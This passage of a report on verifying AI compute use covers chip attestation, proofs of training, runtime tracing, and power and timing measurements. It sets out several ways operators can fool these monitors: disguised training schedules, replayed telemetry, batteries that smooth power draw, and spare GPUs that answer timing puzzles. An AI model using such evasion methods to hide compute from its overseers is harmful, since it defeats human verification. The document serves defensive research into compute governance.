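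Technical standards will fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, reached its final draft in spring 2026, but Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that it was not yet final. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and is meant to help providers show that they comply with Article 12. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European draft covers how to implement logging and choose which events to record. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* entry shows that this draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and that publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

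## How can an outsider tell that the monitor is genuine?

A valid signature on a log entry shows only that someone used a particular key. The verifier still has to find out whether the key belongs to a real accelerator, and whether that accelerator is running the approved monitor or an altered copy. Attestation can establish both, and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already support it.

### An attestation exchange

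Suppose a regulator wants to check GPU 48213, the chip in the sample log entry. The exchange has six steps, the first of which takes place years earlier:

1. During manufacturing, Nvidia fuses a unique private key into the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host computer never have access to this key. Certificates connect the chip's signatures to the company.
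2. At start-up, secure boot blocks any firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed.
3. The chip hashes the firmware as it loads. The signature check would accept an old version with a known flaw, because Nvidia signed that version too, but the hash shows which version is running.
4. The regulator sends the chip a fresh random number.
5. The chip puts this number, the firmware hashes and its security settings into a report. It signs the report with a key derived from the identity in its fuses.
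6. The regulator checks the certificates, the signature and the random number. It then compares the hashes with reference values, the known hashes of approved firmware.

If the operator altered the firmware and then submitted a report saved the week before, the report would contain the wrong random number, so the regulator would reject it.

Nvidia runs a service that performs the last step for its customers. The service also checks a report from the server's Intel or AMD processor, because a protected virtual machine (a software computer running inside a real one) controls the GPU from that processor. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, anyone who compromises this virtual machine also effectively undermines the GPU's protection.

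After a successful check, a cloud customer typically releases a secret, such as the key that decrypts its model. A regulator has no such secret to withhold, because the operator already has its own models and data. A failed check therefore has no consequence unless the law treats it as a breach or the chip needs a licence to run.

The result also depends on who supplies the reference values. A match with Nvidia's list shows that the firmware is an official release, but outsiders can't fully examine what that release does because most of the code behind Nvidia's protection is closed. A cautious verifier of a compliance monitor would want to read the source code, compile it and put the resulting hash on its own list.

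### Which Nvidia systems support it now

Nvidia's protection no longer stops at a single GPU, but the largest group it can cover depends on the generation.

| Generation | System | Largest protected configuration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | H100 and H200 | One GPU in the standard mode; eight GPUs and four switches in a mode called Protected PCIe |
| Blackwell | HGX B200 and B300 servers | Eight GPUs, with encrypted links between them |
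| Grace Blackwell | GB300 rack | 72 GPUs, through a mode announced on 21 October 2026 |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 GPUs and 36 main processors as one protected system |

In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, attestation covers the GPUs and the switches, but NVIDIA left the links between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. Blackwell servers encrypt those links and can also protect groups of one, two or four GPUs, according to Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor. The Rubin entry comes from NVIDIA's current product page.

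A training job on 10,000 GPUs would still fill 1,250 eight-GPU servers or 139 of the 72-GPU racks, and the verifier would have to check a report from each server or rack. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential-computing conference held in June, included a talk on Nvidia's technology whose abstract listed among the new challenges attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system.

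The newest systems have also had less outside scrutiny. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* examined one protected H100 at a time, on a platform that did not support protection across several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* covered eight B200s, but it measured only speed and assumed the security worked.

In that benchmark, protection reduced throughput by about 1–3% for well-configured inference and 10–13% for training on eight GPUs. The entire training slowdown came from encrypting traffic between the chips, and it would add three or four days to a 30-day training run. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal inference performance, but it measured losses of 1.0% to 7.5% in its own tests on a B300 server, depending on the workload.

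Protecting data on a GPU also restricts monitoring. In confidential mode, Nvidia disables detailed profiling of GPU programs and limits fine-grained timers, since both could leak protected data. WAVE, the system for checking a model's size, collects its counts with an Nvidia profiler, so it probably couldn't run on a GPU in this mode. The benchmark found that confidential mode did not increase energy use. This is encouraging for monitors that rely on power readings, but the benchmark didn't test whether those monitors would still work.

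### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation covers what a chip loaded, not what the program does later, and Nvidia says it typically happens once, at start-up. Repeating it every hour would detect a restart with different firmware, but it might not detect an attacker who has taken control of a running program, because the chip would report the same hashes it calculated when the program loaded.

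Attestation doesn't test the sensors either, so the verifier needs independent instruments to check their accuracy.

A third gap is that the verifier can challenge only the chips it knows about. An operator could attest 8,000 GPUs perfectly and train a forbidden model on 2,000 others. Ansari considers a global chip registry feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced chips in 2023. But anyone starting a registry now would have to find the chips already sold, including smuggled ones. The hidden chips needn't be in one building. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using chips on several continents, linked by ordinary internet connections.

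Confidential computing doesn't guarantee that a protected system will keep running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* says that anyone who controls the host computer can shut the system down at will. Attestation can show that a monitor is genuine only if the monitor replies, so the accelerator's operating envelope has to treat ten minutes of silence as a breach.

### Proving how a developer made or tested a model

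Standard attestation covers firmware and other software. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends it to what a developer does with a model or dataset, so that a regulator could check a claim about either without seeing the model or data.

Suppose a developer claims that a secret model M scores 70% on a set of test questions D. The developer loads both into a protected virtual machine running measurement software that the regulator has approved. The software hashes M and D, runs the test and hashes the result:

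score = Eval(M, D)

The processor signs a report containing these hashes, the name of the operation, the regulator's random number and the GPU's own attestation. The regulator can then be confident that the model with that hash got that score on those questions.

The same method works for training, fine-tuning and compressing models, and for answering prompts. Proofs can also form a chain, in which one might show that the developer made model B by fine-tuning model A on a particular dataset, and another that model B produced a certain answer. This chain would show how a model was changed, whereas a log of weight hashes shows only that it was.

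Large datasets create a difficulty, because they don't fit into protected memory and training software reads them from disk in random order. An ordinary hash of the records would change with the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each record b separately and multiply the results:

MSH = ∏ h(b)^n(b)

Here n(b) is the number of times record b occurs. If three records have the toy hashes 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105 in any order. If someone replaces the second record with one whose hash is 6, the product becomes 126. The real system multiplies modulo a 2,048-bit prime, which makes it impractical to find a substitute record that leaves the product unchanged. It also attaches each record's position to the record before hashing, so an operator who controls the disk can't secretly return one record when the program requests another.

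Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the cost on one H100. These are some of their results with the data on disk, except for the chat tests, which involve no dataset:

| Operation | Time without proof | Time with proof | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma (4 billion) | 362 minutes | 370 minutes | 2% |
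| Testing Llama (8 billion) on a standard exam | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
| A 50-question chat with Llama | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
| Single-question proof with Llama | 15 seconds | 43 seconds | 198% |
| Calculating statistics of a dataset | 332 minutes | 577 minutes | 74% |

The increases look larger here than in the original because Chantasantitam and colleagues divide the extra time by the total time, including the proof. They report a 66% increase for the single-question proof, which nearly tripled the time. Most of the extra time is a fixed period of about 27 seconds for hashing the model, which a busy service could spread over many answers. All the tests ran in confidential mode, so the figures exclude any slowdown caused by the mode itself.

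Shavit's scheme would have an inspector repeat parts of the training on a trusted cluster. PAL\*M avoids that work by relying on the hardware. Its security depends on the assumption that the Intel processor and the Nvidia GPU work as described, and its security claims don't cover side channels (unintended leaks through signals such as timing or power use) or physical attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with formal verification software, but under the same assumptions. A hostile operator with the server in its own building may be able to violate those assumptions.

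They also leave proofs of distributed training to future work, so the method does not yet extend to frontier models. A proof covers only what happened inside the protected machine. After passing the test, a developer could fine-tune a copy elsewhere and deploy that copy. To rule this out, the regulator would need to check the hash of the model that is served to users.

### Following a program while it runs

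*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the hijacking of approved software after it has loaded. Most of the team works at Nvidia. The system tracks the path a program takes through its own code, on both the main processor and the GPU.

Before deployment, the program is divided into blocks of instructions, and every permitted jump between blocks is mapped. As the program runs, extra code records each block the program enters. A verifier then checks that every jump in the record is on the map.

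A GPU can run thousands of threads at once, so recording every thread separately would produce too much data to manage. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the active threads in a warp all execute the same instruction. Lindenmeier and colleagues therefore record one entry per warp, which cuts the data by a factor of up to 32. If the threads in a warp take different branches, the GPU runs the branches one after another and the system records each one.

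The system also records which program the main processor launches on the GPU, from which point in its code, and with how many threads. Otherwise an attacker could substitute one approved program for another. For example, a robot might report that the way is clear because it is running a genuine model that is unsuitable for detecting obstacles, even though every hash is on the approved list.

In their main security test, Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced a published attack that made a GPU run a function it should never have reached. A check at loading time would have missed the attack because the function belonged to the approved program. The verifier caught it because the jump to that function wasn't on the map of allowed jumps.

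However, the checking was very slow. The tests covered eight image-processing models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. Recording every block cut throughput by a factor of 15.5 to 120, while recording only the start of each function cut it by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9. One common image classifier still handled 82 images a second, which is enough for many robots, but few data centres would accept even the smallest of these slowdowns. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Hardware tracing on ordinary processors has an overhead of less than 5%, but Nvidia GPUs have no public equivalent.

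WarpGuard is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the operating system, the GPU drivers or Nvidia's CUDA software. It therefore suits an honest operator worried about outside attackers, such as a hospital protecting an AI device, much better than a regulator worried about the operator. The prototype also records what the main processor does without checking it, and a person has to inspect the list of launches. It doesn't cover GPU code compiled during the run, which some AI software requires, and a hijacked GPU program might corrupt the records before they reach the verifier.

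A monitor can follow a permitted path through its code and still give a wrong answer. If an attacker changed its traffic limit in memory from 1 gigabyte per second to 10, the monitor would run the approved instructions but report traffic between the two limits as compliant. WarpGuard isn't designed to detect such changes, so a monitor would also have to protect its stored limits.

### Three protections for telemetry

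A compliance monitor doesn't need full tracing, but it needs readings the operator can't forge. Rahman and Tajdari say their training classifier would need three protections on hardware the operator owns.

The monitor needs a protected read path from the counters, because otherwise software with enough privileges could return invented values. It also needs an authenticated channel to the verifier. The device must sign its readings with a key rooted in the hardware and include a fresh random number, or the operator could record the readings from a day of ordinary inference and send them again during a training run. Finally, secure boot must cover the monitoring software, including the classifier's weights and the code that prepares its inputs. Otherwise, the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

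Existing GPUs supply much of the technology for signing readings and checking software at start-up. Protecting the readings on their way to the monitor is harder, because Nvidia designed its isolation to protect the virtual machine from the server's owner. In confidential mode, the GPU exchanges encrypted messages with a driver inside the protected virtual machine, so a monitor there could receive readings that the owner can't alter. But the AI developer normally controls that virtual machine and is often the party the verifier wants to monitor.

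Giving the monitor its own virtual machine wouldn't easily solve this. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* states that, in its container system, all the GPUs on a server must belong to one protected virtual machine. The verifier could instead insist on approving everything in the developer's virtual machine, including the monitor. This would be secure but very intrusive, because the developer would need permission for every software update.

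Nvidia's newest mode, Confidential Bare Metal, worsens the conflict. It removes the virtual machine and, as Super Protocol explains, requires customers to build and secure the operating system and everything above it themselves. This appeals to an AI company that doesn't trust its data-centre provider, but it gives the company control of the software that a compliance monitor would depend on. The GPU's own firmware seems a better place for the monitor, because only Nvidia can sign that firmware. The verifier would then have to persuade Nvidia to build the monitor or a government to require it.

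### How the protection can fail

The number of chips a security weakness affects matters to a verifier at least as much as how hard the weakness is to exploit.

| Weakness | Possible consequence | How far it spreads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical access | The owner extracts secrets or changes how the monitor works | Usually one chip at a time |
| Firmware flaw | An altered monitor runs while its attestation looks normal | Every chip with that firmware, until an update |
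| Leaked key | Another machine signs false reports | One chip for a device key; potentially every chip for a manufacturer's key |
| Side channel | Signals such as power use or timing reveal secrets | One chip, or many if they share the secret |
| Replay | An old report passes as a new one | Any chip whose reports lack a fresh random number |
| Supply chain | The chip contains a hidden weakness before delivery | A whole production run |

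Recent findings cover several of these classes. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites studies, some as recent as 2026, that found flaws in the protected virtual machines of both AMD and Intel. Fixing them requires updates to the processors' firmware and microcode (the low-level instructions inside a processor). For GPUs, it cites earlier work on electromagnetic leaks, cache leaks and weak isolation between customers who share a chip. The team behind the review also reported its own security findings to Nvidia.

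When a flaw becomes known, a verifier can remove the vulnerable version from its reference values so that unpatched machines fail attestation. Until the manufacturer has a fix, though, the verifier must either accept doubtful reports or reject honest operators who can't fix the problem themselves. Some flaws may have no software fix. Ansari notes that if researchers break a cryptographic method built into the silicon, owners may have to replace the hardware.

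Protection against physical attack is partial. Nvidia's threat model covers an attacker who intercepts traffic between the processor and the GPU, but not one who opens the chip package to probe its internal connections. Ansari quotes the RAND report's conclusion that existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

The monitor is also an attractive target. It holds a signing key, accepts updates and can observe every job on the machine. If it can also throttle the chip, an intruder who takes over the monitor could disrupt a hospital's diagnostic service or a competitor's training run. An intruder who controlled the update system could do this to thousands of machines at once. Adding a monitor therefore makes new attacks possible, even if every operator is honest.

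Designers can limit the damage from a compromised monitor by restricting what it can read. An intruder who takes over a monitor that reads nine numbers a second learns much less than one who takes over a monitor that reads users' conversations. Keeping the program small also helps, because it leaves fewer places for flaws and lets outside experts review the code more thoroughly. Additions such as content checks and detailed profiling make a monitor more informative, but they also make it larger and more valuable to an attacker.

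### Companies, criminals and states

Ansari divides potential cheats into three tiers. The first is commercial companies, which mostly want to avoid fees or reporting. Ansari expects them to look for firmware flaws or disguise their workloads, and argues that signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle deal with software weaknesses.

The second tier consists of well-funded groups outside government that operate where the law is weak. They could physically attack selected chips, in some cases with equipment that anyone can buy. Ansari doubts that the proposed security blocks, which are tiny and scattered across a chip, could withstand these attacks. The blocks' transistor budget looks tight once designers add defences against side channels and deliberately induced faults.

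States, the third tier, have laboratories that can open a chip, study it and edit its circuits. But Ansari argues that doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive for any state, and considers a hidden weakness inserted during design or manufacturing the more serious threat.

Ansari uses these tiers to argue for tamper evidence over tamper-proofing. For companies and criminal groups, cheating only has to cost more than complying, but for states it has to leave evidence that inspectors can find. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much a state fears discovery.

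The argument is strongest for attacks that the operator must repeat on every chip. Suppose a state has 100,000 declared GPUs and tampers with 1,000 of them to hide a training run. If tampering always leaves visible traces, the earlier sampling calculation shows that 300 random inspections will probably expose the state. If it has to alter 10,000 chips, the inspections will almost certainly expose it. The state will therefore probably get caught even if the protection on each chip is imperfect.

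Tamper evidence is much weaker against attacks that spread. If the state opens ten chips to look for a firmware flaw, the same 300 inspections have only a 3% chance of including one of the ten. If the state finds a flaw that it can exploit through software alone, the other 99,990 chips will show no physical damage. Nor would an attack that used a leaked manufacturer's key or a weakness introduced at the factory leave any damage for an inspector to find. Tamper evidence should therefore be the standard for the chip's packaging, while signing keys and firmware need protection that prevents attacks from succeeding.

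The enclosure proposed for the guarantee processor combines the two approaches. According to Ansari, it would wipe the secret keys on detecting an intrusion, and might also blow fuses to disable the chip permanently. A chip without its key can't sign reports, so a remote verifier would notice that the signed reports had stopped. But an accident during shipping or repair could destroy an expensive accelerator, and an honest owner would have to explain why it had stopped reporting.

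The comparison with nuclear inspections is also limited because model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. Inspectors can account for nuclear material by weighing and counting it, but a state that hides a 60-day training run could copy the finished weights to another country before an inspector opens the first chip. The inspector might still prove that the state had cheated, which may be enough to deter a government that fears sanctions. To stop a government that would accept them, the hardware would have to resist tampering for at least as long as the training takes.

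## Can outside measurements check what the system reports?

An operator who controls the software between a chip's sensors and its signing key can feed in invented readings, or old ones from permitted work, and the chip will sign them as genuine. Including a fresh random number in each report doesn't help, because the chip would sign the old readings as part of a new message. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a better classifier doesn't help either, because replayed readings did come from permitted work.

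A measuring instrument that belongs to the verifier can expose false readings in a system's signed log. An idle A100 draws roughly 60 to 100 watts, and a fully loaded one about 370. If the log shows 80 watts for an hour in which the verifier's meter on the power cable read 370, one of them is wrong, and the verifier has more reason to trust the meter it installed. A log that replays readings recorded during busy inference is harder to catch because its average power may match the meter's, but its peaks and dips will probably occur at different times.

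The operator can avoid both contradictions by reporting true readings and lying only about what the chip was doing. To detect that lie, the outside instrument's measurements have to reveal something about the computation itself.

### How much hidden work an energy reading allows

Since the energy used per operation varies so much, a verifier must accept any total that the declared work could have used at its most expensive. An operator who runs the declared work cheaply can spend the difference on something else. In their analysis of power draw, Kimpson and colleagues derive the limit:

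hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE] / r_hidden

Here C is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each declared operation could use, ΔE is the uncertainty about idle power and other overheads, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit in the time left over from the declared work.

In measurements on an A100, each declared 16-bit operation used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, each hidden 8-bit operation used 0.51, and the overhead uncertainty was 41 watts. If the declared job uses 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second, its arithmetic could draw from 144 to 287 watts. That 143-watt range plus the 41 watts of overhead uncertainty could power about 360 trillion hidden operations per second, which is 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

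That is a worst case, and an operator may not be able to reach all the extremes at once. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule to match the expected energy, and it hid at least 41%. But they couldn't control the chip's clock speed on their cloud platform, so they couldn't measure the effect of voltage, which could widen the range further.

The limit falls to 5.9% under the strictest conditions considered, which include letting the verifier re-run the declared work at an observed operating point. This is a big improvement, but the same limit on each of 100,000 A100s would still leave room for 10²⁵ operations in about nine weeks. An energy total is therefore useful mainly for checking work that the verifier can repeat.

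### A probe on one GPU's power cable

The shape of the power signal provides more information than its total. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe, a loop that senses changes in current, around the cables supplying one Nvidia H200 and took five-second recordings at 10 million samples per second. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 open language models, each during inference and three forms of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. A two-stage random forest, similar to Rahman and Tajdari's, was 97% accurate in classifying recordings of models excluded from its training data.

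A slower instrument may be enough. Almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% at 1/256 of the original sampling rate.

They then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four strategies on all 17 models. Chunking splits each weight update into small pieces separated by inference. Throttling slows training, and dilution mixes real training steps with decoy inference. Diluted LoRA also uses decoys, but trains only a small set of add-on weights, so the update takes up about 1% of the recording.

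| Disguise | Detected after training on ordinary recordings | Detected after also training on the other three disguises | Training throughput lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chunking | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

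The detection ranges are confidence intervals across the 17 models, and the throughput losses come from four of them. A 60-day training run would take about 83 days with a 28% loss and 195 with a 69% loss. Diluted LoRA is the hardest to detect, but it limits which weights the operator can change, so it is better suited to adapting an existing model than to building a new one.

The extra rule flags a brief, deep dip in the current with mostly low-frequency content, the pattern a weight update produces. Gargiulo and Kulp designed it after seeing diluted LoRA defeat the classifier, so the 98–100% result doesn't show how well the rule would work against a new disguise. The rule also added some false alarms on recordings they had not used to calibrate it.

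A later test suggests that the 97% would not carry over easily to other workloads. Kimpson applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to new recordings from an H200. The version trained on disguises caught all three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference, but also labelled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The version trained without them mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed the best-hidden run. This is not a direct comparison, because Kimpson's model was much smaller and the equipment differed. Still, a verifier would have to test a classifier on each site's permitted work before relying on it.

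Kimpson's own monitor, which compares electrical current with recordings of declared work, can fail without anyone cheating. In one test, the recordings used to build the monitor omitted idle time, but the recordings used to set its alarm threshold included it. The monitor therefore scored idle time as highly abnormal, which pushed the threshold above the scores for training. It then missed all 188 hidden training episodes and raised no false alarms. A verifier can catch this particular fault by running known training as a test, because the working monitor flagged all of it and the faulty one flagged only 0.17%.

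### The rhythm of a whole data centre

A meter on a building's power supply is much easier to install and guard than a probe on every GPU, which would also be expensive. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, and their power draw drops by about 30% during the exchange. Kimpson and colleagues look for the resulting once-a-second rhythm in their simulation of facility power.

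The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows, so a test for one fixed frequency loses it. They borrowed a tracking method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and calculates how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

V = (total contrast along the path − total steps in frequency) / number of frames

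Contrast is the logarithm of a frequency's power relative to the typical power in the same frame, and one step is 1/16 of a cycle per second. If the rhythm has a contrast of 2 in every frame and moves one step in every other frame, V is about 1.5. The alarm threshold was about 0.91, and a sample of simulated inference scored 0.73.

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training, even with severe drift. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of steady training but only 23% of training with moderate drift. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32% because the averaging smooths out the rhythm.

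A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window would still mean about three false alarms a day at a compliant facility, which is why the test described earlier runs over a full day. That test caught 87% of runs under the strongest disguise, which randomly varies how much data the chips process before each weight update. The disguise doesn't reduce throughput, but it makes the model learn less efficiently. In a small experiment, a 30-million-parameter model trained this way needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality.

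Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 runs with this disguise, and 25 resembled inference so closely that the day-long test would not have flagged them no matter how long it ran. But an operator who needs nearly twice as much computation also has to use more chips or hide the run for longer, which gives other monitoring more chance to find it.

All of these power readings are synthetic. The simulated training follows published measurements of real data centres, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real readings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, a meter will raise more false alarms at honest facilities.

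Some other loads have a similar rhythm. The power controller on a single A100 produced a cycle that repeated 0.31 to 0.45 times per second whenever its load varied. This should matter less in a large facility because the controllers don't act in unison. With 10,000 chips, their combined signal grows about 100-fold, while a synchronised training signal grows 10,000-fold. Large batches of inference are a bigger concern, since they can repeat the same work on many chips at regular intervals. The verifier could keep a list of each facility's known rhythms and ignore them, but an operator who saw the list could adjust a training run to match one of those frequencies.

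Batteries could hide the rhythm completely by charging during each dip in power use and discharging during each peak. An operator might have an innocent reason to install them, because grid operators also want smoother loads. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter either between the batteries and the chips or on the batteries themselves. A meter on the batteries would work because the power flowing in and out of them would follow the same rhythm. If the batteries are inside the server racks, the meters would have to be there too.

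### Timed puzzles for untrusted machines

A verifier with no instrument on site can still time a chip's responses. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers four situations. In the hardest, both the GPU and its host computer may report false information. The verifier sends a puzzle containing a fresh random number and measures how long the answer takes. If a supposedly idle GPU responds late, another program is probably using it.

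Researchers tested three kinds of puzzle that keep different parts of the chip busy. One is a search for an input with a rare hash, which mainly uses memory and general-purpose cores. Another is a long chain of calculations that the chip must do in order. The third uses large matrix multiplications, which run on the same specialised cores as most AI work. Larger language models running on the same GPU generally delayed the answers more. The time a hash search takes depends on luck, so the verifier needs many answers before a delay means much, while the time for the chain is much more predictable.

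Their fourth test checks what is in the GPU's memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data that the operator can't compress. At unpredictable moments, it asks for a hash that depends on that data and a new random number. An operator who has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model must fetch it over a slower link. Fetching it added more than 350 milliseconds, so these response times were clearly separate from those recorded when the data had stayed on the GPU.

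The memory test uses almost no extra power but occupies most of the GPU's memory, so it suits a chip that should be idle or running a small model. The other puzzles use less memory but run continuously, which takes computing power away from legitimate work.

Monfared and colleagues do not set formal thresholds or measure false-positive and false-negative rates. They also acknowledge that another GPU of the same model could answer the puzzle. This is a serious loophole, since an operator could keep a few undeclared H100s just to answer puzzles. Challenging every declared chip at once would make this much more expensive. Even then, a late answer would show only that a chip was busy, possibly with work other than training.

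### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification: features built into AI chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could verify compliance alone if states fully implemented it. To do so, a layer has to check that declared work is genuine and permitted, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no secret data centres.

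None of the instruments above does all of this. The framework uses the distinction between training and inference as a supplement, because it is too coarse to verify most rules. Its version of the analogue layer also needs trusted computers to repeat random parts of the declared work, and the meters then check whether that work accounts for the power used. For secret data centres, the verifier would have to trace chips from the factory or lock them so that they won't run forbidden work. Timed puzzles don't fit neatly into any layer, because they run on the chip but rely on the verifier's clock.

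Network taps copy some or all of the data passing between machines, so an analyst can check whether the declared job would have produced that traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), described earlier, proposes one such design, which hashes all traffic at the edge of a cluster. The design doesn't address whether a declared workload is permitted.

Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but the connecting hardware is often proprietary or packaged with the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign it. The links in Nvidia's Blackwell servers are also encrypted, so tapped traffic would be unreadable unless the operator shared the key.

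The three personnel layers need no new hardware. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini listed 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, any of whom might reveal a violation. Staff could also expose an attack on the technical layers, because someone has to open the chips or install the hidden batteries. But a government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and fewer people will need to know as AI does more of the engineering.

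| Instrument | Position | Sampling rate | What the verifier has to trust | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in telemetry | On the chip | About 1 reading a second | The chip, its firmware and the path to the signature | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models |
| Current probe | On a GPU's power cable | 200,000 to 10 million a second | The probe and its reference recordings | 1,610 short recordings and 23.4 hours of longer ones, all from H200s |
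| Facility meter | On the building's power supply | At least 2 a second | The meter, and that no batteries smooth the load behind it | Simulation |
| Timed puzzles | Sent over the network | Continuous, or at random intervals of up to two minutes | The verifier's clock, and that no spare GPU answers | Tests on two GPU models, without error rates |
| Network tap | On data cables | All traffic or a random sample | The tap, and access to the original data or the encryption key | Design proposals |

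Combining instruments helps most when they have different weaknesses. Hidden batteries could defeat a facility's power meter without affecting a network tap. A second meter beside the first would add very little, because the same batteries could defeat both.

### Equipment that neither side trusts

An outside sensor shifts the problem of trust from the system's reports to the sensor. The operator can reach the sensor and may tamper with it. The operator also has reason to fear that the sensor is spying, because attacks cited by Gargiulo and Kulp have used physical signals to recover the design and weights of AI models.

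Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar conflict for decades. The operator of a modern, highly automated nuclear plant and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may both need the same expensive measurements. Sharing equipment saves money and reduces workers' exposure to radiation. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes the conditions for sharing it. Tolk worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and Zendel at the IAEA.

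They say that inspectors must treat the partner as a potential adversary with a nation's resources. This adversary knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, can practise on an identical copy and can make a perfect counterfeit of a damaged enclosure. It can also change what a sensor measures without touching the sensor, for example by adding shielding around radioactive material. Batteries behind a power meter would change what the meter measures in much the same way.

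The IAEA's procedures deal with the inspector's distrust at several points:

- The equipment stays under seal, and the operator can open it only with the IAEA present. The IAEA approves and installs every software update.
- Tamper-indicating enclosures cover the sensor and its cables, and the equipment authenticates the data before the operator has a chance to alter it.
- Experts look for weaknesses in the whole arrangement as the parties will use it, in addition to testing the instrument itself.
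- The operator declares its material before seeing the measurement.

The last rule matters because every measurement has some error. An operator who saw a scale read 2% low could declare 2% less material and keep the rest. A data-centre operator who saw the energy reading first could likewise misstate its jobs by as much as the margin of error allows. The verifier should therefore collect the declaration first and avoid revealing which readings came close to triggering an alarm.

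Tolk and Zendel also warn that adding authentication to a finished design is expensive and may be impossible. But operators sometimes already have a suitable sensor. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes a device that sits in the cable from the operator's sensor, as close to the sensor as possible, and sends inspectors an authenticated copy of the sensor's signal. The device doesn't interfere with the plant, and engineers field-tested it at Springfields, a British nuclear site. A similar device on a server's existing power sensors might cost less than a new probe, although the verifier would still have to check that those sensors were accurate.

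The parties can protect the host by agreeing on what the equipment may reveal. Finch and colleagues suggest starting with data that is unlikely to be sensitive, such as the weight and movement of spent-fuel containers. For data centres, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes simple, open designs that both sides examine. The operator would take apart a random sample of the devices and physically limit what the rest can transmit. The parties could also limit the sampling rate, since a facility meter that takes two readings a second should reveal far less about a model than a probe that takes 10 million.

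Analysis of the data needs similar safeguards. The same proposal describes a shared computing cluster in which the verifier supplies and secures the machines, while the operator supervises their use and controls everything that leaves the room. The verifier can then run its analysis on hardware it trusts, and the operator doesn't have to rely on that hardware to keep its data confidential.

These arrangements are a burden even at nuclear sites. If sealed equipment fails, the operator may have to wait for an inspector before anyone can repair it. Monitoring AI closely could require a sensor for every accelerator, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much more practical, but its larger margin of error would leave more room for hidden work.

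Nuclear safeguards also offer a sensible way to treat alarms. Kimpson compares an alarm from the current probe to what the IAEA calls an anomaly, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation. The operator might have made a mistake or had a good reason to change the declared workload.

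## Can the monitor enforce limits as well as report breaches?

An investigation can take weeks, and the operator can keep breaching the limit in the meantime. A monitor can enforce the limit at once if it controls something the machine needs, such as its clock, its data links or its permission to start. But its mistakes can then do more harm, because a false shutdown can idle a whole data centre rather than just waste an investigator's time.

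### Six responses and the cost of a false alarm

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a training job on 10,000 GPUs. The job saves a checkpoint every hour, and the operator needs an hour to clear the alarm.

| Response | Effect on the job | Cost of the false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | None | Staff time |
| Require approval | It can finish, but the next job has to wait | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours, if another job was ready |
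| Slow down | It runs at a fifth of its normal speed | 8,000 GPU-hours |
| Restrict connections | Pods can't exchange results quickly, so training nearly stops | Almost 10,000 GPU-hours |
| Move to a safe state | It saves its weights and waits | 10,000 GPU-hours, plus the time to save and reload |
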